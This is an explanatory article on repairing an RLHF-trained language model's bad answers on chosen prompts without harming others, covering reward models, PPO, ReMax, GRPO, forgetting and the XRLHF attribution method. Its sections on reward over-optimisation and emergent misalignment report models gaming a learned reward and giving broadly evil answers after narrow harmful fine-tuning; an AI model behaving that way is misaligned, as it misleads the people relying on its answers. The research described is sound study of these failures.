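# Repairing an RLHF-trained language model on chosen prompts without harming its other answers

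## What does it mean to repair an RLHF-trained model on chosen prompts?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It helped turn models that continue a text into assistants that answer questions. An assistant trained this way may answer most requests well but some badly, and its developers may want to correct the bad answers without harming the rest. Targeted repair is further training, or some other change to the model, for that purpose.

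*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small failure of this kind. A user asks what to wear to a job interview at a local coffee shop the next day. The user says that the place is very relaxed and most of the customers are students, but wants to appear professional. The model suggests soft leggings or high-rise jeans with a loose-fitting tee, perhaps a cropped sweater or jacket, and flared pants for someone who follows trends. The answer is polite and harmless, and it would be reasonable advice for a weekend with friends, but it is wrong for a user who wants to look professional at an interview.

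Developers could easily train the model to recommend a blazer here. But the same model also advises people who want casual clothes, and a careless correction could make it recommend blazers to them too. A repair therefore aims to improve the answers to the chosen prompts while keeping the answers to all other prompts about as good as before. Liu and colleagues propose a method called XRLHF, which looks for the training data behind the bad answers, weakens that data's influence on the scoring model used in RLHF, and then retrains the language model.

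In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, an action is a response, so the model itself is a policy that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The original policy is the RLHF-trained model before repair.

### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained model to imitate good demonstration answers. The second stage is reward modelling. The SFT model writes two responses to a prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a preference pair. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which scores a response to a prompt with a single number. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a linear layer added. In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the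 language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Liu and colleagues used 20% of their training data for the first stage and 40% for each of the other two.

Annotators supply comparisons and the reward model has to produce scores, so training needs a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

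Here x is the prompt and r is the score. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose the reward model currently gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the probability is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. If the annotator had marked the other response as better, the difference would be −1.0, the probability 0.269 and the loss 1.313. Each pair pushes the two scores apart with a strength of one minus the probability, which is 0.269 for the label that agrees with the current scores and 0.731 for the one that contradicts them. The contradicting label therefore has almost three times the effect, which is useful if it is right but gives an annotator's mistake more weight than a correct judgement about the same two responses if it is wrong.

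*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, points out that the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would fit the example as well as 2.0 and 1.0. The loss doesn't compare scores across prompts, so a 1.4 on a question about clothes need not mean the same quality as a 1.4 on a question about tax.

In the third stage the policy does not simply chase the highest score. Its objective is

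expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. To compute it for one prompt, take the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. Imagine a prompt with only two possible responses. The SFT model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training shifts this to 0.8 and 0.2:

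KL = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

If the responses score 2.0 and 1.0, the shift raises the expected reward from 1.5 to 1.8. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.019 and the objective rises to 1.781. With β at 2, the penalty is 0.385, which exceeds the 0.3 gain in reward, so the best policy stays closer to the SFT model.

The KL penalty is larger for making a rare response common than for dropping a common one. Moving half of the probability to a response that the SFT model gave one time in a thousand produces a divergence of about 2.8, while dropping one of two equally likely responses produces only 0.69. A model can therefore lose a good answer with a fairly small penalty if the replacement was already common. The divergence is also averaged over a particular set of prompts, so changes to answers on other prompts add nothing to the penalty. Both points matter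 for repair because XRLHF uses a KL term, measured from the original policy, to preserve good answers.

### How PPO and ReMax raise the score

Liu and colleagues tested their repair on models whose third training stage used one of two algorithms. The older and better known is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

PPO starts by letting the current policy write responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model then scores each finished response. A response may run to several hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), and one score for the whole does not show which of them helped. PPO therefore trains a further network, the value model, to predict at every token how much reward is still to come. The difference between successive predictions, plus any reward received in between, gives the token's advantage:

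advantage = reward at this token + value after it − value before it

Say the value model predicts 0.9 before the word "blazer" and 1.2 after it, with no reward at that token. The advantage is +0.3, so training should make "blazer" more likely in that position.

Generating text is slow, so PPO takes more than one training step on each batch; Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives one to four as common practice. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and it clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1:

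objective = min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

Clipping switches off the update only for tokens that have already moved far enough in the desired direction. With ε = 0.2 and the advantage of +0.3, if the probability of "blazer" has risen from 0.10 to 0.11, the ratio is 1.1, which is inside the band, so training keeps raising it. At 0.13 the ratio is 1.3, and the minimum is the clipped term, 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. This term doesn't change with the probability, so training stops raising it. If the probability has instead fallen to 0.07, the minimum is the unclipped term, and training raises the probability again. When the advantage is negative, training lowers the probability and stops once the token is rare enough.

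Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy from the version that generated that batch. The updated policy then becomes the new starting point, so the policy can still drift a long way over thousands of batches. The KL penalty discourages this drift.

The value model is about as large as the language model and must also be trained. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that for a model with seven billion parameters, the value model and its training apparatus took up 46% of the GPU memory, against 4% for the reward model. They argue that RLHF does not need a value model. A value model is useful when the environment is random or when an episode takes a long time to finish, as in the strategy game StarCraft II. In RLHF, the next state is the old text plus one token, and models of up to about seven billion parameters usually finish a response within ten seconds. The reward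 arrives only at the end, so one can find out what a response is worth by finishing it and scoring it.

Li and colleagues therefore went back to REINFORCE, an older algorithm that multiplies the update for each sampled response by its reward. Plain REINFORCE is unstable on large language models. In one small batch of prompts and responses for Llama-2-7B, rewards ranged from −14.25 to 7.25, so a few prompts with extreme scores can dominate an update. Much of that spread may not reflect the quality of the responses, since reward scores are comparable only within a prompt.

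ReMax removes it by generating two responses to each prompt. One is an ordinary random sample. The other is the greedy response, which takes the most probable token at every step. The reward model scores both, and the update weight is the difference:

weight = r(x, sampled response) − r(x, greedy response)

If the sampled response scores 1.4 and the greedy one 1.1, the weight is 1.4 − 1.1 = +0.3, and training raises the probability of the sampled response in proportion. A second sample scoring 0.6 would have a weight of −0.5, so training would lower its probability. Plain REINFORCE would have raised both, because both scores are positive. The greedy score does not depend on which response is sampled, so subtracting it leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged, as Li and colleagues prove. They also prove that the subtraction reduces noise, but only for a much simpler setting with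 two possible actions, and only while the better action does not yet dominate.

ReMax gives every token in a response the same weight. If a response recommends a blazer and leggings, the update makes both suggestions more likely or both less likely, and their effects can be separated only by comparing many samples. PPO's value model can, at least in principle, credit each suggestion separately, but ReMax trained Llama-2-7B about 1.6 times as fast as PPO.

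Li and colleagues compared the models by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. With GPT-4 judging responses to 805 prompts, ReMax beat the SFT model 81.4% of the time and PPO beat it 78.3% of the time. Chance alone could produce a gap of that size on so few prompts, so the two methods are probably about equally good, though ReMax needs less computing power.

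Developers have since largely moved on from both. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change in published training recipes. OpenAI's InstructGPT used PPO in 2022. By 2024, Llama 3 and Tülu 3 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without sampling new responses during training. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central again, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

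GRPO also has no value model, but it computes its baseline from a group of answers sampled for the same prompt. Suppose four answers score 1.4, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.6. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation is 0.29, so the best answer has an advantage of (1.4 − 1.0) / 0.29, or about 1.4, and the worst has an advantage of about −1.4. In 2026 several developers, including DeepSeek with its V4 model, trained ten or more specialist models and then trained one general model to match the relevant specialist, token by token, on the general model's own responses. Lambert and Timbers note that this pattern is spreading but is not universal; GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 were still trained with more conventional stages of reinforcement learning.

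This change affects what a repair can work with. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about reinforcement learning after pretraining, distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. When a program supplies the reward, there are no preference pairs to which a bad answer could be traced. Lambert adds that many versions of RLHF code for reasoning models turn the KL penalty off entirely. A repair that depends on this penalty would have to add its own. Developers still need some form of learned or human judgement for questions that a unit test can't check, such as whether an outfit suits an interview.

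### Why bad answers survive training

The simplest cause is a wrong label. Liu and colleagues give an example from full-hh-rlhf, a public set of about 112,000 training dialogues that they used in their experiments. A user asks where to learn about selling on Amazon. The chosen response tells the user to "check out this page" without saying which page, and mentions webinars and articles in general terms. The rejected response names the Seller Central page, lists what it covers, and recommends training courses and forums. Most readers would reverse the label. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to score vague answers slightly higher, and the policy then learns to produce them.

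A correct label can also do harm. In the same dataset, a user asks for comfortable, casual pants for girls. The chosen response recommends leggings, high-waisted pants and flared legs, and an annotator could sensibly have preferred it. Liu and colleagues identify this pair as one of the causes of the coffee-shop answer. The advice suited its own prompt, but the model carried it over to one where it did not belong. Correcting labels would not help, because this label is already correct. The pair may also be why the model gives decent advice about casual clothes, so deleting it could make that advice worse.

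Some bad answers come from gaps in the training data. A reward model trained without any comparisons about tax forms will still score answers about them, but each score is a guess based on what the model learned about other subjects. Liu and colleagues mention missing information as a cause of bad answers but limit their study to misleading data. This limit matters because when a failure comes from a gap, no training example caused it, yet a method that searches for the nearest examples will still find some. XRLHF's first step can't repair a gap, because it removes the influence of training examples rather than adding information.

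Even with clean and plentiful data, the policy can optimise the reward too far. A reward model only estimates what people want, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will find responses that score well without being what people want. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Because human labels are costly, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels. They then optimised against the proxy and tracked the gold score, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold score followed a different function of the amount of optimisation for each method, and in both cases the function's coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. According to lecture slides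 by Lambert, the true objective typically improves early in training and then gets worse.

The ReMax experiments contain a milder example. Li and colleagues trained the Mistral-7B model on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 prompts from each of three sources, and measured each resulting model's win rate against an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The starting model won 92.78% of the time. With prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, the win rate rose to 94.28% and then 94.78%, but fell to 92.80% at 40,000 prompts, almost back to where it started. With the two other sources it was already falling at 20,000. Li and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation. Each drop is only one or two points, and sampling error on the 805 test questions is close to one point, but the win rate dropped with all three sources. A repair that trains the policy against a reward model carries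 the same risk, and perhaps a greater one, because it concentrates the training on a small number of prompts.

Several of these causes can combine in a single answer, and a reader cannot tell from the answer alone which ones are involved. Such answers are not rare. In the four combinations of model and dataset that Liu and colleagues tested after PPO or ReMax training, between 24% and 29% of responses to a set of 500 prompts fell below their threshold for a satisfactory answer. The models had between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so these rates are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

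### Target, protected and held-out prompts

A repair involves three sets of prompts. Target prompts are the ones whose answers the repair should improve. Protected prompts already have good answers, and the repair procedure uses these prompts to try to keep those answers unchanged. Held-out prompts play no part in the repair and serve only to test whether it worked.

Liu and colleagues formed the first two groups from 500 prompts that they set aside from the training data. The original policy answered each prompt, and a publicly available reward model scored the answers. To make scores comparable across prompts, Liu and colleagues subtracted the score of the SFT model's answer to the same prompt. They counted an answer as bad if it scored below a threshold. To choose the threshold, they had human evaluators sort a random sample of 50 answers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and picked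 a value that separated the two. For the smallest model, opt-1.3B, 29.4% of the answers fell below the threshold, which gives 147 target prompts and 353 protected ones. The held-out prompts came from the dataset's separate test set.

A deployed model receives millions of different prompts, and the protected group is a sample of a few hundred that stands in for all the prompts whose answers the repair should not harm. Good results on that sample show only that the procedure can preserve answers to the prompts it was given to protect.

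The usual measure is the win rate of the repaired model over the original policy, where 50% means that neither is better overall. Liu and colleagues count a win when the repaired model's response receives the higher score. Ties are not wins under this definition, so a repair that left every protected answer exactly as it was would have a win rate of zero. In practice, models sample their responses and exact ties are rare, so two copies of the same policy would each win about half the time. The win rate also ignores margins, so improving a phrase slightly counts as much as fixing a bad answer, and introducing a dangerous answer counts no more than introducing a clumsy sentence.

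A single win rate can also hide a lot, depending on which prompts it covers. The following invented figures compare each of four repaired models with the same original policy on 150 target prompts, 350 protected prompts and a large held-out set.

| Repaired model | Win rate on target prompts | Win rate on protected prompts | Win rate on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 85% | 50% | 50% |
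| X | 85% | 25% | 30% |
| Y | 85% | 50% | 35% |
| Z | 75% | 50% | 60% |

W, X and Y improve equally on the target prompts, and Z improves least. W's other answers stayed as they were, while X's got worse. Y's damage is easy to miss, because the procedure protected the answers to the prompts it was given but harmed the answers to held-out prompts. Pooling the target and protected prompts would not reveal this damage, since W and Y both score 60.5%. Only the held-out column distinguishes them, and it also shows that most users would want Z, despite its smaller gain on the target prompts.

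When Liu and colleagues repaired a PPO-trained opt-1.3B model without the KL term that protects good answers, the repaired model won on 84.1% of the target prompts but only 39.2% of the target and protected prompts taken together, with GPT-4 as the judge.

They conclude that some loss on the protected prompts is unavoidable, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. But that theorem concerns averages over all possible problems, so it does not rule out a harmless repair of one particular model. A crude counterexample is a system that stores a good answer to each target prompt, returns it whenever exactly that prompt arrives, and passes every other prompt to the original policy. The target answers improve and nothing else changes, as with model W. However, a user who wrote "café" instead of "coffee shop" would still get the answer with the leggings. A useful repair has to improve the answer to that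 user's question too, without changing the answer to the one about casual pants.

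## Why does training on some prompts change the answers to others?

A language model uses the same weights to produce all its answers, unlike a lookup table, which stores each answer separately. A training step that changes one answer therefore usually changes others. Correcting the model's answer about the coffee-shop interview can also correct its answer to a user who writes "café" instead, but it may also lead the model to recommend blazers for a weekend with friends.

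### What one training step does to another prompt

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break this spread down into factors. Suppose a training step uses prompt x with the desired answer y, and x′ is some other prompt. To keep the mathematics simple, let every answer be a single word. The model gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. After one small step, the log-probabilities of the answers to x′ change by approximately

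Δ log π(x′) = −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

where η is the learning rate.

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the training prompt. In supervised training, it equals the current probabilities minus the desired ones. If the model answers the coffee-shop question with "blazer" 20% of the time, "jeans" 30% and "leggings" 50%, and the desired answer is "blazer", then G is (−0.8, 0.3, 0.5). The minus sign in the formula reverses these signs, so the step pushes "blazer" up and the other two down. Once the model is nearly certain of the desired answer, G is close to zero, and further training on that example has little effect on the answer to any prompt.

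K is a similarity kernel, computed by multiplying the derivatives of the logits at x′ with respect to every weight in the model by the same derivatives at x. It is large when the weights that would change the answer to x would also change the answer to x′. K measures similarity for this particular model, which may not match a person's idea of similarity.

A depends only on the current prediction at x′. Raising all the logits by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so A subtracts the average push, weighted by the current probabilities, from the push on each answer.

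Now let x′ be a question about what to wear to meet friends at the weekend, which the model answers with "blazer" 10% of the time, "jeans" 50% and "leggings" 40%. K is really a matrix, but a single number will do here. If η × K is 0.4, the pushes on the logits are

0.4 × (0.8, −0.3, −0.5) = (0.32, −0.12, −0.20)

Their weighted average is −0.108. Subtracting it gives changes in log-probability of 0.428, −0.012 and −0.092, so the probability of "blazer" rises from 10% to about 15%. On a dissimilar prompt, the model might have to finish the sentence "She opened the wardrobe and took out her". With the same starting probabilities and η × K of only 0.01, the probability of "blazer" rises from 10% to 10.1%.

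The repair needs a large K for the user who wrote "café", but a large K for the weekend question causes a side effect. The formula does not distinguish between these cases. The weekend question may well be among the prompts that change most, because it shares its subject, its setting and much of its wording with the interview question.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, demonstrates the effect on a network that recognises handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 made the network more likely to answer "4" when shown a 9, but had almost no effect on its answers to a 0. Ren used a large learning rate to make the difference visible. The ranking of which digits affected which stayed fairly stable over most of training, so the effects of single steps added up. These effects faded as the network approached its final state. The formula is a first-order approximation,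 and Ren notes that the terms it leaves out can matter over a long training run.

A language model's response has many tokens, so the change at one token is a sum of such products over all the tokens of the training response. The input to each product is the prompt plus the text written so far. Computing the kernel this way takes a lot of computation, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies the formula only to the first token of each response.

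Ren also looked for this kind of spread in language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. He fine-tuned them on 5,000 prompts with their preferred responses, and for 500 of those prompts he tracked the probability of various other responses. One of these was the preferred response to a different training prompt. It did not answer the question, but its probability still rose throughout training, more slowly than that of the correct response. Ren suggests that this may explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned for another. The coffee-shop answer looks like an example, since the advice about leggings suited the prompt it came from.

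### Pushing an answer down

Preference training also lowers the probability of bad answers, and this can go wrong even on the prompt being trained. In a lowering step of strength s, the bad answer's logit falls by s × (1 − its probability). Every other answer's logit rises by s × that answer's probability, so the most likely of them rises most.

The table shows two such steps for a model with four possible answers to the coffee-shop question. Both start from the same probabilities and have a strength of 2, which is larger than in a normal training step.

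| Answer | Before | After pushing down "swimsuit" | After pushing down "leggings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leggings | 70% | 87.8% | 48.2% |
| Jeans | 20% | 9.2% | 37.4% |
| Blazer | 8% | 2.9% | 11.8% |
| Swimsuit | 2% | 0.1% | 2.6% |

Lowering the probability of "swimsuit" frees less than two percentage points, yet "leggings" gains almost 18 points. Most of that gain comes from "jeans" and "blazer", which were not being suppressed, and the one good answer loses almost two-thirds of its probability. Lowering "leggings" does less harm, but "jeans" gains far more than "blazer" because it was the next most likely answer, and a lowering step contains no information about which of the remaining answers is right.

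Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. In a simplified model where only the last layer learns, the suppressed response always loses probability and the most likely other response always gains. The effect is stronger when the probabilities are concentrated on a few responses, and when the suppressed response was already unlikely. According to Ren, the effect can also spread to other prompts through the kernel.

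The squeezing effect may explain why running DPO for too long makes even the preferred responses less likely. In a single step, raising one response and lowering the other by the same amount in the same context cancels the squeezing. But the two responses in a preference pair soon diverge, and after that they no longer share a context. In a toy model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, Ren found that raising steps alone flattened the probabilities, while paired raising and lowering steps concentrated them.

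Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, warn that the effect of one step may not describe a whole training run. They used the finished model's answers to held-out prompts as the destination of the run, then calculated at earlier checkpoints whether the lowering part of the update moved the model towards that destination or away from it. They could examine the lowering and raising parts separately because gradients add.

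When training consisted only of lowering steps, those steps led towards the final answers, which agrees with the one-step account. In DPO, they had no clear effect of this kind on prompts like the training prompts. On related prompts from another dataset, they first led away from the final answers and later towards them. In PPO and GRPO, they consistently led away from the final answers, offsetting the raising steps. Wang and colleagues think this may help the model keep exploring alternatives.

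The test compares updates with the answers the model ended up giving, good or bad, and does not measure how concentrated the probabilities became. It therefore doesn't contradict the squeezing effect in a single step. But it means that a developer repairing a model with PPO can't assume that updates lowering an answer's probability will keep moving probability to the same most likely answer until training ends.

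### Can the damage be predicted from the new task alone?

Nobody can compute the kernel for every prompt a deployed model might receive. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) looked for a simpler quantity that would predict forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before the new training.

One study compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on four tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, was trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model was trained to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO for the language models, a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. Dozens of models were trained with different settings, and the language models were then tested on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. With reinforcement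 learning, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the models learned the new task. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but the models lost much more of their earlier abilities.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. In a repair, those prompts would be the target prompts, so a developer could estimate the damage to other answers without testing them all.

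The KL divergence between two models depends on their order. *RL's Razor* averages over the original model's responses, while the RLHF penalty averages over the new policy's. If a policy moves from giving two responses 50% probability each to giving them 99% and 1%, the divergence is 0.64 in the RLHF penalty and 1.61 in *RL's Razor*, which gives more weight to the near loss of a common response.

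To test the relationship further, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small image task. They trained a network to recognise items of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It answered with a digit, and any even digit was correct for an even image. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothes. A quadratic curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), across both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58. The reversed KL divergence, which is the version used in RLHF, did almost as well here, at 0.93. The relationship was weaker but still strong for the language models, with an R² of 0.71.

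In the image task, many sets of labels would give perfect accuracy. To test the cause directly, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set closest to what the network already does, which in effect removes the labels of the wrong parity and keeps the others in their original proportions. Supervised training on these "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the answers it trains on, not from the algorithm itself.

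In on-policy training, the model learns from responses it has just produced, so it mostly shifts probability among answers it already gives. Training on an outside dataset can pull it towards answers it would almost never have written. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared two on-policy methods with two offline ones, and only one method in each pair used wrong answers. Models trained with either on-policy method forgot less, and using wrong answers made little difference. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest policy that solves the task. Real neural networks do not satisfy those assumptions, and the proof defines "closest" by the KL divergence in the RLHF order, not the order that best predicted forgetting.

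### A weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The drop is the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on the tasks the model was not being trained on.

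| Training task | Drop after supervised fine-tuning | Drop after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 36.4 | −0.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the arithmetic puzzle also worsened this model's answers to general requests. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of such requests, fell from 41.6% to zero. With reinforcement learning on the same puzzle instead, the win rate was 42.0%.

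But KL divergence was a weaker guide in these experiments. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52 across all the models, methods and tasks, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. In some cases, a larger divergence came with less forgetting. When Llama 3.2 1B trained on general knowledge using a larger model's answers, its KL divergence was 48.4 and its scores on other tasks fell by 28.9 points. When it trained on its own correct answers, the divergence was only 39.3, but those scores fell by 34.6 points.

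The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, while Chen and colleagues report a straight-line correlation over tasks with very different responses. The KL divergence reached 1,254.7 for one model trained on the puzzle but was only 0.4 for another trained on general knowledge. Chen and colleagues also estimated each divergence from just 100 examples. Their results still show that a developer can't tell how much damage training did from the KL divergence alone. For the small Llama model, GRPO on the puzzle produced a divergence of 70.6 with no loss elsewhere, whereas supervised fine-tuning on instruction following produced a divergence of 61.1 and a loss of 26.2 points.

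Both groups credit on-policy data but explain its benefit differently. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that it keeps the policy close to the original. Chen and colleagues use a simulation in which a model's probabilities form two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training moves some probability out of the old hump to cover the new answers, while reinforcement learning mostly shifts the new hump toward them. With only one hump, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than supervised training. It also began to forget in the two-hump simulation when the new answers were far from anything the model already produced. The second result could matter for a repair if the original policy almost never writes a good answer to the target prompt.

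Chen and colleagues also tested other explanations. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most of their experiments. Models trained with REINFORCE, which doesn't compare answers within a group as GRPO does, also forgot much less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. However, they learned less too. On the arithmetic puzzle, the larger Llama gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO, so weaker training may explain some of the reduced forgetting.

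In Chen and colleagues' most puzzling result, language models forgot a lot after training on their own correct answers. *RL's Razor* shows mathematically that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers produces the always-correct distribution closest to the model's own. This is very similar to the oracle labels in the image task, which caused the least forgetting. A likely reason for the different outcome is that Chen and colleagues drew five answers per prompt and trained on them twice. A model can fit such a small sample too closely and end up far from the distribution the sample came from, and the large KL divergences suggest that this happened. When Chen and colleagues instead drew new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training caused little or no forgetting. A repair that trains on the model's own answers may therefore need to draw new ones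 during training.

Both studies measured forgetting mainly on benchmarks far from the new task. A model can keep its general-knowledge score and still recommend blazers for the weekend. Low forgetting on those benchmarks is encouraging for a repair, but it is weak evidence about the prompts nearest to the target, which are probably most at risk, judging by the kernel.

### When a narrow change spreads widely

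Training can also change answers to prompts that seem unrelated to the training data. Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that these models gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, although they could still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Later experiments produced the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. Training a single rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to the weights, was enough to produce the effect.

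Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that fine-tuning on harmful data changes the answers to other prompts through ordinary generalisation, and that one can predict before training where the effect will be strongest. A common explanation is instead that the model learns to play an evil character and then plays it everywhere. They tested 12 combinations of six models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and four harmful datasets. Before fine-tuning, they ran the training prompts through each model and averaged its internal activations to find the centre of the training data. They then measured how far 822 other prompts lay from that centre. After fine-tuning, another AI model scored the answers to those prompts for evilness from 0 to 100.

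The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that the spread follows a pattern, but the figure probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from the network layer with the best correlation. Part of the correlation may also arise because open-ended prompts, which leave more room for an evil answer, lay closer to three of the four datasets, the exception being the insecure code.

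Two further experiments are evidence against the explanation based on a single evil character. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote training examples to present the same content as either advice or code. The code versions caused on average 52.5% less misalignment on ordinary questions, which were closer in form to advice. For each type of training data, they also looked for a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to misalignment. In the Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

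In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result. A model's activations on a test prompt before fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations on training and test prompts in partly overlapping directions. The researchers tried different learning schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. Others have tried to prevent the spread of misalignment with a KL penalty.

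Activation distance and the kernel, which compares gradients, are different measures, but both suggest that a change spreads most to prompts the model already processes similarly. Developers could measure activation distances before a repair and check the nearest prompts first. For the coffee-shop repair, the question about casual pants would probably be among the first to check. However, the evidence for this comes from deliberately harmful training data, and the distances may be less informative for small, well-meant corrections.

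## How can a bad answer be traced to the preference data behind it?

If training on a prompt mainly affects answers to prompts that the model processes similarly, a bad answer may have come from training data that the model processes similarly. XRLHF uses this idea to search for the preference pairs behind a given answer.

Data attribution methods estimate how removing a preference pair would change an answer, without repeating the training. Removing the pair and retraining would be the surest test, but Liu and colleagues trained their dialogue reward models on 44,800 pairs, so testing each one would take 44,800 training runs. Testing pairs one at a time would also miss those that matter only in combination.

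### How XRLHF selects preference pairs

The reward model's last transformer layer turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the features φ(x, y). The linear layer on top of it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

A bad answer is a single response, but a preference pair contains two. XRLHF therefore represents each pair by the difference between their features:

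Δ = φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)

The product θ · Δ is the pair's margin, the amount by which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Liu and colleagues reason that training makes these margins large, so a bad answer should also have a high reward if its features are close to some of the differences Δ or equal a weighted average of them. Those pairs would then explain the high reward.

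A convex combination is a weighted average whose weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their convex combinations. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

For each bad answer, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Compute the answer's features. If they lie outside the convex hull of all the training differences, replace them with the nearest point in the hull.
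2. Rank the training pairs by the distance between their differences and this point.
3. Add the nearest remaining pair to the selected set.
4. Use a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, to look for a convex combination of the selected differences that equals the point. If there is one, stop and return the set and its weights. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

As an example, imagine a reward model with only two features, which measure how comfortable and how fashionable the recommended clothes are. Real features rarely have such a clear meaning. The weights are (2, 4), and the answer recommending leggings has the features (0.5, 0.5), so its reward is 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. There are three training pairs:

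| Pair | Difference | Margin | Distance from the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.71 |
| B | (0, 1) | 4 | 0.71 |
| C | (3, 3) | 18 | 3.54 |

The answer lies halfway between A and B, so it is in the hull and step 1 does not move it. A and B are equally near. If the algorithm adds A first, it cannot produce (0.5, 0.5) from A alone, so it adds B. The linear program then finds that 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5), and the algorithm stops without adding C. The same weights reproduce the reward, since 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.

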